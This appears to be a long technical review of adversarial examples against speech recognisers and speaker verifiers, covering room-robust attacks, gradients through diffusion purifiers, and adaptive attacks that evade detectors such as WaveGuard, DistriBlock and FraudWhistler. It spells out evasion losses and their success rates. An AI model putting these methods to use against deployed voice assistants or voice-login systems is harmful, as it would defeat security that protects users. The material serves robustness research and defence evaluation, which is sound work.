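Several teams brought EOT into speech around 2019 to make adversarial examples that survive playback through a loudspeaker. They described each room by its impulse response, the pattern of echoes that a microphone would record after a single click. Combining a recording with this pattern, an operation called convolution, simulates playback in the room. If the response is 1, 0, 0.5, the microphone receives the direct sound and then an echo at half strength two samples later. A recording with the samples 10, 20, 30 becomes 10, 20, 35, 10, 15. Convolution is differentiable,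 so the attacker can average over many rooms:

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[L\big(f((x+\delta)*r),\,t\big)\big]$$

Here r is a random impulse response and * stands for convolution. *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2021) describes the main versions. In 2019, Qin and colleagues attacked the Lingvo recogniser using a room simulator and a penalty for audible noise. Esmaeilpour and colleagues call the attack's fooling rate very high. Imperio, an attack by Schönherr and colleagues, targeted the Kaldi recogniser by maximising the probability of the target transcript over a set of simulated rooms. Metamorph used impulse responses for pairs of loudspeakers and microphones at different distances, and succeeded about 90% of the time against DeepSpeech.

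These results are not equally strong evidence that such attacks work in real rooms. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) point out that Qin and colleagues tested the robustness of their examples only in simulation. The Schönherr team played its examples through a loudspeaker. For that team's attack in an office, Ettenhofer and colleagues cite a word error rate of 74% measured against the target phrase, so most of the target words were missing or wrong.

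Ettenhofer and colleagues tested how well simulation predicts real playback. At each step of the optimisation, they made eight copies of the example, applied a different simulated room response to each, and added background noise and a small random delay. The delay keeps the optimiser from relying on exactly where the recogniser cuts the audio into frames. A neural network generated new room responses throughout. The recogniser output a four-word target phrase exactly in 86% of simulated tests, but in none of the tests in a real office with the loudspeaker 50 centimetres from the microphone.

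They then restricted the simulated rooms to different ranges of reverberation time, which measures how long echoes take to die away. The best range, 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, raised the success rate in the office to 8.4%, and two of the 50 recordings worked every time. The evidence is mixed on whether matching the simulation to the room helps. The Schönherr team had found that it made their attack worse, but the two studies used different recognisers, rooms and equipment.

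The attack also worked better when it was optimised over more simulated rooms. With a fixed pool of 32 room responses, its success rate in simulation was between 14% and 18%, and with 128 it was between 46% and 48%. The lower rate reflects the same overfitting that spoiled the attack on random padding. Making the attack robust to different rooms also made the perturbation louder. For the four-word phrase, the average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 24.4 dB for an ordinary attack to 14.8 dB for one optimised over rooms.

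The gap between 86% and zero shows the main weakness of EOT. It optimises the average over the distribution that the attacker chose to simulate, which doesn't guarantee success in conditions outside it. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation left out how loudspeakers and microphones alter the sound. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues faced a similar problem with their printed objects and included the printer's colour errors among the random transformations. An attacker facing a randomised defence is in a better position because the defence's own code specifies the distribution.

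### Gradients through diffusion purifiers

Purification processes an input to remove a possible perturbation before the model receives it. Diffusion purifiers do this with a generative network trained to remove noise. AudioPure, the defence that Wu and colleagues propose, first drowns the perturbation in random noise z:

$$x_{noisy} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;z$$

The constant ᾱ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the recording remains. The network then removes the noise in several steps, three by default, and each step uses the output of the one before. The noise stage is easy to differentiate because its derivative is √ᾱ. The removal steps are harder, and the attacker has three main ways to handle them.

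Full backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every pass through the network and applies the chain rule to them in reverse. For a given draw of the noise, it gives the exact gradient of the purifier's computation. Memory use grows with the number of steps, so a purifier with many steps can exceed the memory of a graphics card. The gradient can also vanish or explode over many steps.

The adjoint method saves memory by recomputing the intermediate recordings instead of storing them. It treats noise removal as a continuous process described by a differential equation, then solves a second equation that runs the process in reverse and computes the gradient along the way. The reverse run must use the same random noise as the original run, or it would compute the gradient of a different purification. Wu and colleagues used this method to attack AudioPure and report that it avoids running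 out of memory. The method requires additional computation and introduces some numerical error, since the recomputed recordings may not exactly match the originals.

AudioPure kept 84% accuracy under the attack, but an error in this gradient could have made the attack weaker. Wu and colleagues consider the gradients accurate and report that averaging over more random draws barely changed the result. Averaging reduces random error but not systematic error. Comparing the adjoint gradient with full backpropagation on the same noise would test for systematic error directly, and should be manageable for a purifier with only three steps.

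The least demanding option is the identity approximation, a form of BPDA. The attacker runs the purifier forwards, discards its intermediate results and applies the model's gradient directly to the recording. This needs hardly more memory than attacking the undefended model, but it ignores how the purifier responds to changes in its input. The approximation should get worse as the purifier adds more noise, because the output then depends less on the original recording.

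The identity approximation worked well against PixelDefend, an older image purifier built on a different type of generative network. Its developers had dismissed attacks on the complete system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required, and they claimed 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce this to 9%. An attack may therefore not need the purifier's true gradient, though this result doesn't establish how well the approximation works on diffusion models.

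Diffusion purifiers are also random, so attackers usually combine any of these methods with EOT. An attacker who knows the random numbers in advance can skip EOT's averaging and attack one fixed version of the purifier. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (*PurSAMERE*, 2026) cite tests on images in which random purifiers may lose most of their accuracy under this kind of attack. They acknowledge that assuming the attacker knows the random numbers may be less practical, but argue that it gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy. Their own purifier uses fixed noise samples, so it doesn't rely on keeping random numbers secret.

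### Getting past a detector

The usual attack on a detector combines two aims, producing the target output and avoiding detection, in a single loss. If d is the detector's score and any score above zero raises the alarm, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \lambda\, d(x+\delta)$$

where λ sets how much weight the detector gets. The loss that Tramèr and colleagues used against the transcript-comparing speech detector has this form, with a weight of 1 on the second term.

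Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why a joint loss often fails. Suppose an attack ends with a detector score of −5 but hasn't changed the original output. The detector would have accepted any score below zero, so the attack used part of its limited perturbation to lower a score that was already low enough, which they call perturbation waste. A different λ might have prevented this, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance, and a value that works at the start of the optimisation may be wrong near the end.

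Their first remedy is to work on one condition at a time. At each step the attacker follows

$$\begin{cases}\nabla L & \text{if the model does not yet output } t\\ \nabla d & \text{if it does}\end{cases}$$

Alternating between the two gradients removes λ, but they often point in nearly opposite directions. When they do, each step towards the target raises the detector's score, and the next step lowers the score but loses the target, so the steps keep undoing each other.

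The second remedy removes the part of each step that affects the other condition. When the attacker is working on the output, the step follows

$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla d}{\|\nabla d\|^2}\,\nabla d$$

and the two gradients swap roles when the attacker is working on the detector. Take a case with two audio samples, where ∇L is (2, 1) and ∇d is (−1, 0). A descent step along ∇L alone would lower both samples, and lowering the first one would raise the detector's score. The formula gives (0, 1), so the attacker lowers only the second sample. The loss still falls, though more slowly, and the detector's score stays the same. This holds exactly only for very small steps, because both gradients change as the input moves. If the gradients are exactly opposite, the formula leaves nothing to follow.

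Bryniarski and colleagues tested both remedies on four image detectors that no one had broken. They reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 0%, while the detectors did worse than random guessing. One of the four plants "honeypots" in the classifier, weaknesses that attract attacks and leave a recognisable trace. A one-step attack cut that classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated the attack's images from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994. The detector's developers had reported a 2% success rate for attacks. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 5% of clean images, both remedies succeeded on nearly every image. When it was set to wrongly flag half of clean images, the one-at-a-time method succeeded on about 50% of attempts and the orthogonal method on 93%.

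These attacks assume that the attacker has full access to the detector and can compute gradients through it. If a speech detector compares two transcripts or rounds the audio, the attacker first needs a smooth substitute for its score.

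## Adaptive attacks on input transformations and detectors

Adversarial examples tend to be fragile. The attacker fits the perturbation to the exact samples of one recording, so rounding the samples or discarding some of them can undo it, while ordinary speech usually survives the same treatment. Some defences therefore give the model only the altered audio. Others run the model on both the original and the altered audio and reject the recording if the outputs disagree. Developers have reported high detection rates for both kinds of defence, mostly against attackers who didn't know about them.

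### WaveGuard

WaveGuard, a detector that Hussain and colleagues proposed in 2021, transcribes the incoming recording x, applies a transformation g to x, transcribes the result, and computes the character error rate (CER) between the two transcripts. It flags the recording if the CER exceeds a threshold. In one test clip, a speaker says "this is no place for you", but a perturbation makes the recogniser output "hey google". After four of the five transformations that Hussain and colleagues tried, the recogniser returned the spoken sentence, so the CER between the two transcripts was high.

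The five transformations discard different information:

- **Resampling** reduces the recording from 16,000 to 6,000 samples per second, then interpolates back to 16,000.
- **Quantisation** rounds each sample to one of 64 levels.
- **Filtering** turns down frequencies far above or below the centre of the clip's spectrum.
- **Mel inversion** reduces the recording to a Mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in 80 frequency bands over time, and rebuilds a waveform from it. The spectrogram doesn't record phase (where each wave is in its cycle), so the rebuilding step has to estimate it.
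- **Linear predictive coding (LPC)** describes each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 samples before it plus a remainder:

$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k\,x(n-k) + e(n)$$

The weights a_k describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract, and the remainder e(n) represents the sound source, such as the vocal cords. The transformation keeps the weights for each 25-millisecond window and replaces the remainder with random noise. Like Mel inversion, it mainly keeps the information a listener needs to recognise the words. A perturbation has to change that information to survive either transformation.

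Hussain and colleagues first tested four unaware attacks on 100 clips from Common Voice. These were Carlini and Wagner's attack, a universal perturbation, and two attacks by Qin and colleagues, one that hides the noise beneath the speech and one that survives simulated room echoes. The AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 for every combination of attack and transformation. Most of the lower values came from the universal perturbation, which only garbles the spoken words, so the two transcripts differ less than when the attacker inserts a new phrase. Examples built to survive echoes still gave an AUC of at least 0.93, so that robustness did not extend to these transformations.

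### The adaptive attack on WaveGuard

An attacker who knows about WaveGuard needs both transcripts to match the target phrase t. Hussain and colleagues therefore added a second CTC loss, computed on the transformed audio:

$$\min_\delta\ c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + c_1\,\text{CTC}(x+\delta,\,t) + c_2\,\text{CTC}(g(x+\delta),\,t) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Hussain and colleagues set c₁ and c₂ to 1 and left out the first term in practice. The attack ran for 5,000 steps per clip against DeepSpeech. Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, it lowered the limit after each success. The identity substitute (BPDA) gave a good enough gradient for quantisation and filtering, and they wrote differentiable versions of the other three transformations. They also gave the attacker the random seed for the noise in LPC.

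| Transformation | AUC, unaware Carlini-Wagner attack | Starting limit, adaptive attack | Mean L∞ of the result | Relative loudness | AUC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 0.99 | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 1.00 | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
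| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

With filtering, the attacker needed only a slightly larger perturbation, 92 instead of 81. Quantisation and resampling required larger increases, but the noise stayed below the quiet-room level of −31 dB. The 64 quantisation levels are 1,024 units apart, so a change of 215 affects only the samples that start near a boundary. Changing those samples was enough for the attack to succeed.

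An AUC far below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate adversarial examples as less suspicious than real speech. Quantisation slightly changed the transcripts of clean recordings, while the attack had optimised the adversarial examples to keep their transcripts the same. A developer could flag recordings whose transcripts are too stable, but the next attacker would then make the transcripts slightly less stable.

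At a perturbation limit of 500, the attack never made audio transformed by Mel inversion or LPC produce the exact target phrase. Raising the limit to 1,000 lowered the AUC to 0.92 for Mel inversion and 0.77 for LPC, and a limit of 4,000 broke both defences. The perturbation that broke LPC averaged 2,167. For Mel inversion, the paper's table gives 2,461 and its text gives 2,479. The attack needed only 81 without a defence, so LPC raised the required perturbation about 27 times and Mel inversion about 30 times. At −15 dB, the peak of the noise is more than a sixth of the peak of the speech.

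At the breaking point for Mel inversion, only 31% of the transformed clips gave the exact target phrase. The attack still broke the detector because the average CER between the transformed transcripts and the target was 0.08, and with this transformation WaveGuard flags a clip only when the CER between its two transcripts exceeds 0.33. Below the breaking point, Mel inversion caught more attacks than LPC when false alarms had to be very rare, so Hussain and colleagues recommend it for systems that serve the public.

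These numbers depend heavily on the gradient used in the attack. Hussain and colleagues first attacked LPC with the identity substitute and raised the limit to 16,000, at which the noise is louder than the speech. The detector still caught every example, which suggested that the gradient was bad. When they used a differentiable version of the same transformation, a limit of 2,167 was enough to evade the detector. A better optimiser might need less, so 2,167 is an upper bound on the distortion an attacker needs.

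### Is speech harder to attack than images?

Hussain and colleagues argue that transformations can protect speech better than images because a speech recogniser outputs a sequence. The attacker has to make the recogniser output the intended symbol in every frame, both before and after the transformation, and in a recurrent network each frame's output also depends on other frames. An attack on an image classifier only has to keep one label the same before and after the transformation.

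Their own results only partly support this. The attack on filtering also had to control two full transcripts, yet it needed hardly any extra noise. The same was true when Tramèr and colleagues attacked the detector that compares the opening of a recording with its full transcript. If sequences were the main obstacle, these two defences should also have taken much more noise to beat.

Speaker recognition offers another test of the sequence explanation, because the system returns one similarity score instead of a transcript. If that explanation is right, Mel inversion and LPC should lose their advantage there. In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured how much more a distortion lowers the score of an adversarial example than that of a genuine recording. For filtering, this gap fell from 0.18 under an unaware attack to −0.16 under an adaptive one, so the adaptive examples were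 more stable than genuine speech. For LPC, the gap barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.16. For Griffin-Lim, which rebuilds audio from a Mel spectrogram, it rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

Wang and colleagues' attack may have been too weak, although this result seems to contradict the sequence explanation, since both reconstructions withstood the attack without any sequence to protect. Against Griffin-Lim, the informed attack did worse than the uninformed one, which should not happen. The attack also used substitute gradients for both reconstructions, and the identity substitute had already failed against LPC in the WaveGuard experiments.

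What the transformation discards and how well the attacker can differentiate it fit the results better. This explanation would also apply to images. Räber and colleagues tested the image compressor that fills in realistic detail, and it preserved some accuracy under adaptive attack, while JPEG preserved very little.

Hussain and colleagues also cite a failed transfer attack as evidence that audio differs from images. They took perturbations made for the undefended recogniser and scaled them up to a peak of 8,000. Detection with either reconstruction still reached an AUC of 0.99. This is weak evidence about larger perturbations in general, because scaling up a perturbation doesn't adapt it to the transformation. The transformed transcripts differed from the target by a CER of at least 0.80 at every volume.

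### Later tests of WaveGuard

Recognisers newer than DeepSpeech, an old recurrent network, are still vulnerable to the adversarial examples that WaveGuard is meant to detect. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) tested Whisper, a transformer trained on a very large amount of speech, and found it vulnerable to targeted and untargeted white-box attacks. Its training had made it robust to random noise but not to adversarial examples. These results don't show whether Mel inversion would make Whisper harder or easier to attack than DeepSpeech, so the breaking points of 2,167 and 2,461 apply only to DeepSpeech.

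*Catch Me If You Can* (2021) later used WaveGuard to test how often a detector would notice a new black-box attack on speech recognition. Wang and colleagues applied it to three speaker-recognition tasks and found that it caught between 69% and 86% of attacks, well below its results on transcription. It did worst against a universal perturbation and an attack that hides its noise beneath the speech. The attacker in that comparison knew nothing about WaveGuard, so these results don't measure its robustness to adaptive attacks.

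### DistriBlock and the recogniser's uncertainty

DistriBlock, which Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, introduced, needs only one transcription. At each step, a recogniser assigns a probability to every token (a character or piece of a word) that could come next. Pizarro and colleagues expected an attack to leave these probabilities more spread out. Entropy measures the spread:

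$$H(p) = -\sum_i p(i)\,\log p(i)$$

DistriBlock computes six properties of the token probabilities at each step, including their entropy and how much they change from one step to the next, and summarises each property over the recording. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across tokens. For example, it is about 0.17 if four tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and about 1.28 if they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The simplest version of DistriBlock fits a normal distribution to one of these summary scores on clean speech and flags recordings whose score is improbable, so it needs no adversarial examples for training.

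The most useful single score was the median token probability, averaged over the recording, although Pizarro and colleagues say they don't yet understand why. Across seven recognisers in four languages, it separated targeted attacks from clean speech with an average AUC of 0.99, and from noisy speech with 0.97. It did worse on untargeted attacks, with an average AUC of 0.60 against one black-box attack that changed relatively few words.

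For the adaptive test, Pizarro and colleagues penalised any difference between the example's score s(x + δ) and the average score of clean speech, s̄:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{attack} + \alpha\,\big|\bar{s} - s(x+\delta)\big|, \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

An adaptive attack on the detector DistriBlock started from examples that already produced the target phrase and optimised them for another 1,000 steps. Nearly all of them still produced the phrase afterwards. The average accuracy of the different versions of DistriBlock fell to between 45% and 61%, on a test where guessing gives 50%.

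The noise level, averaged for each recogniser, rose from between −54 and −31 dB to between −18 and −5 dB, so the noise's peak was 9 to 99 times as high as before. (Pizarro and colleagues report these levels with the opposite sign.) Other settings produced quieter noise, but DistriBlock still caught most of those examples.

Pizarro and colleagues then exploited the loudness of the adaptive noise. They ran a low-pass filter and a noise remover over each recording and compared the transcripts before and after, much as WaveGuard does. This raised average accuracy to between 88% and 97%, depending on the version. But they had optimised the adaptive examples only against the uncertainty scores, so the attack did not account for the filter. WaveGuard's filtering also performed very well until an attacker included it in the loss, and then it failed at a perturbation of 92. The combined defence may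 be harder to beat, because noise near −10 dB may be less likely to survive a noise remover and the attacker would have to satisfy the uncertainty scores too. Measuring how much the filter adds would require an attack on both parts together.

*FraudWhistler* and *DistriBlock* both study a model in its final form, while *From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also uses earlier versions saved during training. Its detector, TRAIT, treats the final model's answer as correct, computes each saved version's loss against that answer, and looks for an unusual pattern in the losses over the course of training. It detected more than 97% of adversarial images, texts and audio clips while rejecting 1% of clean ones. Gao and colleagues report that it also resists adaptive attackers who have the saved versions. Such an attacker has to control the loss of many models at once, around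 a hundred in one image experiment. The audio tests involved classification, so they don't show how well TRAIT would work on full transcripts.

### FraudWhistler

A speaker verifier outputs a similarity score, which can be just as unstable as a transcript. FraudWhistler makes eight distorted copies of each recording by adding noise or echo, rounding sample values, compressing the audio, and dropping short stretches of sound or bands of frequencies. It then measures how far the scores move and how much they vary, and a classifier trained only on genuine recordings flags unusual patterns in these measurements. Wang and colleagues left out Mel inversion and LPC because they were too slow.

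FraudWhistler's headline result is 98.7% accuracy against five attacks not designed to evade it. This figure counts an attack as stopped if it was flagged or would have failed anyway, and 17% to 23% of the attacks failed without any defence. FraudWhistler itself flagged 88% of adversarial examples in verification, and 86% and 94% in two identification tasks. It also lowered accuracy on genuine recordings by about 6 percentage points, which people trying to log in would notice.

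The adaptive attack added a loss term for each of the six types of distortion, using a substitute gradient for rounding and averaged gradients for the random distortions. It succeeded more often as Wang and colleagues allowed larger perturbations. When it succeeded about 75% of the time, the signal-to-noise ratio had dropped below 15 dB, so the perturbation had more than 3% as much energy as the speech.

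The paper's claim of 84% worst-case accuracy comes from combining the detector with human hearing. Wang and colleagues asked 31 volunteers to judge 60 recordings each. As the perturbation got louder, the volunteers recognised more adversarial examples and the detector caught fewer. Their accuracies were equal at 84%. On this view, an attacker who makes the noise louder to get past the detector is more likely to be heard.

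That assumes somebody is listening. When a customer logs in to an automated telephone service, there may be no listener, and the detector's accuracy can then fall below 84%. At an attack success rate of 75%, the defended system stops only a quarter of attempts. A bystander would probably also notice fewer attacks than the volunteers in the listening test did, because the volunteers knew they were looking for attacks. According to the paper's description, all 60 recordings were adversarial, so a volunteer who called everything suspicious would have scored 100%.

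### Neural audio codecs

A codec compresses audio for storage or transmission. Neural codecs use a trained network to turn short stretches of sound into vectors, then replace each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. Further codebooks encode the remaining error. For example, if a stretch of sound is represented by the single number 0.73 and the first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, the codec picks 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.23. If the next codebook contains −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the codec picks 0.2, which brings the approximation to 0.7. More codebooks preserve more detail, including more of any perturbation.

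Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (March 2026) studied neural codecs as a filter placed before a recogniser in *Trade offs between capacity and robustness in neural audio codecs*. A codec with few codebooks suppressed perturbations but damaged the speech, while one with many preserved both the speech and the perturbations. An intermediate number gave the fewest transcription errors under gradient-based attacks. They concluded that the benefit persisted against adaptive attackers and that neural codecs did better than traditional compression.

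The adaptive attack that led to that conclusion used the identity substitute and averaged gradients. With a perturbation limit of 0.01 (about 330 in 16-bit units), Whisper's word error rate was between 9% and 11% when the audio first passed through one of three neural codecs. It was 33% with Opus, a conventional codec, and 105% with MP3. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words inserted by the recogniser count as errors.

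In a revised version of the paper, the same team found that the attack had made little progress on its own loss, even with larger perturbations. Choosing the nearest codebook entry makes the output jump suddenly, as rounding does, and the identity substitute ignores these jumps. The team therefore built an attack that uses a smooth approximation of the choice. Such approximations typically combine several entries, giving more weight to nearer ones.

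The new attack caused many more errors at low and intermediate numbers of codebooks, and largely removed the advantage of the intermediate setting. Neural codecs therefore help against attackers who ignore them, but much of the protection they seemed to offer against a poorly adapted attack disappeared when the attacker modelled the codebooks. The revised paper limits this conclusion to untargeted attacks on two recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0.

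Attackers can also optimise a perturbation in a neural codec's internal representation, as Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) do in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*. Such a perturbation should be more likely to survive compression because it consists of patterns that a codec can represent. Earlier attacks on audio language models changed the waveform and, according to the paper, had not been shown to be robust to codec compression.

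### The price in loudness

Attacks beat several of these defences with distortions that most listeners would miss. In WaveGuard, filtering, quantisation and resampling all failed at distortions below −31 dB. The attacks that beat Mel inversion, DistriBlock and FraudWhistler added much more noise. The extra noise helps the defender if someone is likely to hear the recording, such as a person in the same room as a voice assistant.

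The published measurements probably overstate how much audible noise an attacker needs to defeat these defenses. Each gives the noise that one attack needed, and the LPC experiments show how much that amount can fall when the attacker has a better gradient. The adaptive attacks also limited the size of the perturbation without shaping it to human hearing. Qin and colleagues had already used a penalty to hide noise beneath louder speech when attacking undefended systems. An attacker could add the same penalty to an adaptive attack, and the result might be less noticeable than its decibel figure suggests. Mel inversion and LPC should make this harder, because they remove much of the detail that listeners don't notice, but Hussain and colleagues did not include such a penalty in their adaptive attack.

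## Adaptive attacks on randomised, purifying and adversarially trained systems

A filter or codec processes a recording the same way every time, so an attacker can test a perturbation against it and rely on the result. Randomised smoothing and diffusion purification add fresh noise to each recording, which also makes the attacker's gradient noisy. Adversarial training changes the model rather than the recording, by training it on adversarial examples.

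### What smoothing can certify

A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that a small enough perturbation can't change that label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common label appears with probability p_A, and no other label has a probability above p_B. The label then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares of its samples) below

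$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is about 0.64. This guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Wu and colleagues computed such certificates for spoken digits, using 100,000 noisy copies of each clip and a single denoising step before the classifier. They could certify the correct digit for 40% of clips at an L2 radius of 0.25, roughly equivalent to changing all 16,000 samples of a one-second clip by 0.002. At a radius of 1.0, they could certify 21%. This required very loud noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale where speech stays between −1 and 1. The noise reduced accuracy without any attack from 100% to 45%.

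Transcripts are much harder to certify than digits. The usual procedure sets p_B to 1 − p_A, so one output must receive more than half the votes. Suppose a recogniser gets each word of a 20-word sentence right 95% of the time under noise, with independent errors. All 20 words are then right in only 36% of the noisy copies, and the procedure certifies nothing. Length also weakens the guarantee because a given L2 radius allows a smaller change per sample in a longer recording. In a ten-second recording, a change of 0.002 to every sample has an L2 norm of 0.8.

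A developer could still certify the answer to a yes-or-no question about the transcript, such as whether it contains the word "unlock". Each noisy copy gives one vote, and the formula applies as it does to digits. The certificate would not cover the other words.

Olivier and Raj's speech defence combines whole transcripts with ROVER, a method that aligns them and votes on each word. An extra word in one transcript can shift the alignment, so the votes are not separate classification problems with fixed positions, and the certificate doesn't carry over. The defence therefore has to be judged by testing it against attacks. Their adaptive attack took 50 steps with 16 random draws each, which is a reasonable effort against random noise. But it raised the average loss of the individual copies, while the system's output is decided by vote. If the copies' transcripts contain different errors, voting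 can correct some of them, so an attack that pushed every copy towards the same wrong words might do more damage.

### AudioPure under a full-gradient attack

In normal use, the diffusion purifier AudioPure adds much less noise than the certificates require. With AudioPure, the classifier still recognised 97% of clean digits. The adjoint attack reduced accuracy to 84%. It ran for 100 steps and could change each sample by at most 0.002, or about 65 units in 16-bit audio.

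The defender has to choose how much noise to add, and more diffusion steps add more noise. Wu and colleagues measured the percentage of digits that the system still recognised under a ten-step attack. The table gives their results for different numbers of diffusion steps.

| Largest change per sample | 1 step | 3 steps (default) | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
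| 0.004 | 76 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 27 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

A single purification step gives the highest accuracy against the quietest perturbation but fails completely against the loudest. Ten purification steps give almost the same accuracy in every row, but only because the added noise has already destroyed about a third of the digits. Wu and colleagues also prove that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial recordings closer to that of clean ones, but this doesn't rule out individual recordings that still fool the classifier after purification. The accuracies for larger perturbations are probably too high, because the attack ran for only ten steps. At the default purification setting and the smallest perturbation limit, increasing the attack from ten steps to 100 lowered accuracy from 89% to 84%.

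Some of the results suggest real robustness. Accuracy falls as the allowed perturbation grows. FAKEBOB, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries, left accuracy at 86%, so it was slightly weaker than the white-box attack, as expected.

The white-box attacks limited perturbations to either 0.002 per sample or an L2 norm of 0.253. The L2 limit allows every perturbation that the first limit allows, and many more. As expected, a version of AudioPure that purifies spectrograms did worse under the L2 attack, with accuracy of 49% compared with 71% under the first limit. The waveform version scored 84% under both. The optimiser may have got stuck, in which case 84% overstates the defence's robustness, although the remaining adversarial examples may also be hard to find. AudioPure was also weaker on a second dataset, where the system had to tell four keywords apart and a ten-step attack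 lowered accuracy from 91% to 61%.

### Adversarial training, alone and with a denoiser

In adversarial training, the developer looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even for the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In practice, adversarial training uses a short attack to approximate the inner maximum. Wu and colleagues trained a digit classifier on examples from ten steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.002 per sample. Its accuracy was 86% under a ten-step attack of the same kind and 71% under a 100-step one. Training against a short attack therefore protected the classifier only partially against a longer one.

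The adversarially trained classifier was 65% accurate under the L2 attack, which was not used in its training. Wu and colleagues present this as a weakness against unfamiliar attacks. That may explain part of the drop, but the L2 limit also permits more perturbations, which would lower the accuracy of even a classifier that generalised perfectly. FAKEBOB was also unfamiliar, yet the classifier kept 92% accuracy against it, 6 percentage points more than AudioPure. These experiments are only weak evidence that adversarial training fails on new attacks.

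The adversarially trained classifier adds no random noise and has no purifier in front of it, so an attacker can compute its gradient directly. Its 71% accuracy under attack is probably close to what the best attack would leave. AudioPure's accuracy is higher, at 84%, but its gradient is harder to compute, so the best attack could reduce its accuracy further.

In 2022, Joshi and colleagues proposed training a denoiser adversarially and putting it in front of the recogniser. Wu and colleagues tested a version of this on digits. They first trained the denoiser on a stored set of adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier. An adaptive attack with 70 steps reduced accuracy to 1%, so the denoiser had learned to remove only those particular perturbations. They then kept the classifier fixed and trained the denoiser further on examples made against the two together. Accuracy under the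 same attack rose to 41%, while accuracy on clean digits fell from 98% to 90%. Joshi and colleagues had designed the method for full speech recognition, and they might have got better results with it than Wu and colleagues, who were testing it as a rival to their own defence.

### Purifiers for speaker verification

In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) examined which part of a diffusion purifier protects against attack. They put AudioPure in front of ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker verifier, and used an attack that ignored the purifier. Without purification, the attack raised the equal error rate (EER) from 1.25% to 69.35%. An EER above 50% means that impostors tend to score higher than genuine speakers. Under the same attack, the EER was 3.85% with one step of AudioPure and 4.05% with its noise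 but no denoising, so the noise provided nearly all the protection against this attack.

Bai and colleagues therefore replaced the denoiser with a network that predicts helpful noise for each recording. They trained it to keep the verifier's embedding of the processed audio close to that of the clean original, for both clean and adversarial recordings. The network's output n(x) is mixed with random noise z:

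$$\varepsilon(x) = \lambda\,\frac{n(x)}{\|n(x)\|_2} + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\;z, \qquad \lambda = 0.7$$

PnP-Gaussian adds this signal to the recording at full strength. PnP-Diff scales the recording and the noise as a diffusion model would after one step, and PnP-Diff-2 scales them as it would after two. All three run in 1.4% of the recording's duration, compared with 5% for one-step AudioPure.

For the adaptive test, Bai and colleagues computed gradients through the purifier and verifier together. They used 50 steps of MI-FGSM, a variant of PGD that adds up the gradients from earlier steps, and limited each sample's change to 30 units in 16-bit audio. The table gives the EER in per cent. For the last column, they removed the purifier and gave the adaptive examples directly to the verifier.

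| Purifier | Clean recordings | Unaware attack | Adaptive attack | Same examples, purifier removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | – | – |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 | 8.60 |
| Random noise (σ = 0.01) | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 2.40 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30 | 6.70 | 53.30 | 1.20 |
| PnP-Diff | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 | 14.60 |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 | 2.70 |
| PnP-Diff with a retrained denoiser | 2.35 | 5.45 | 20.60 | 5.10 |

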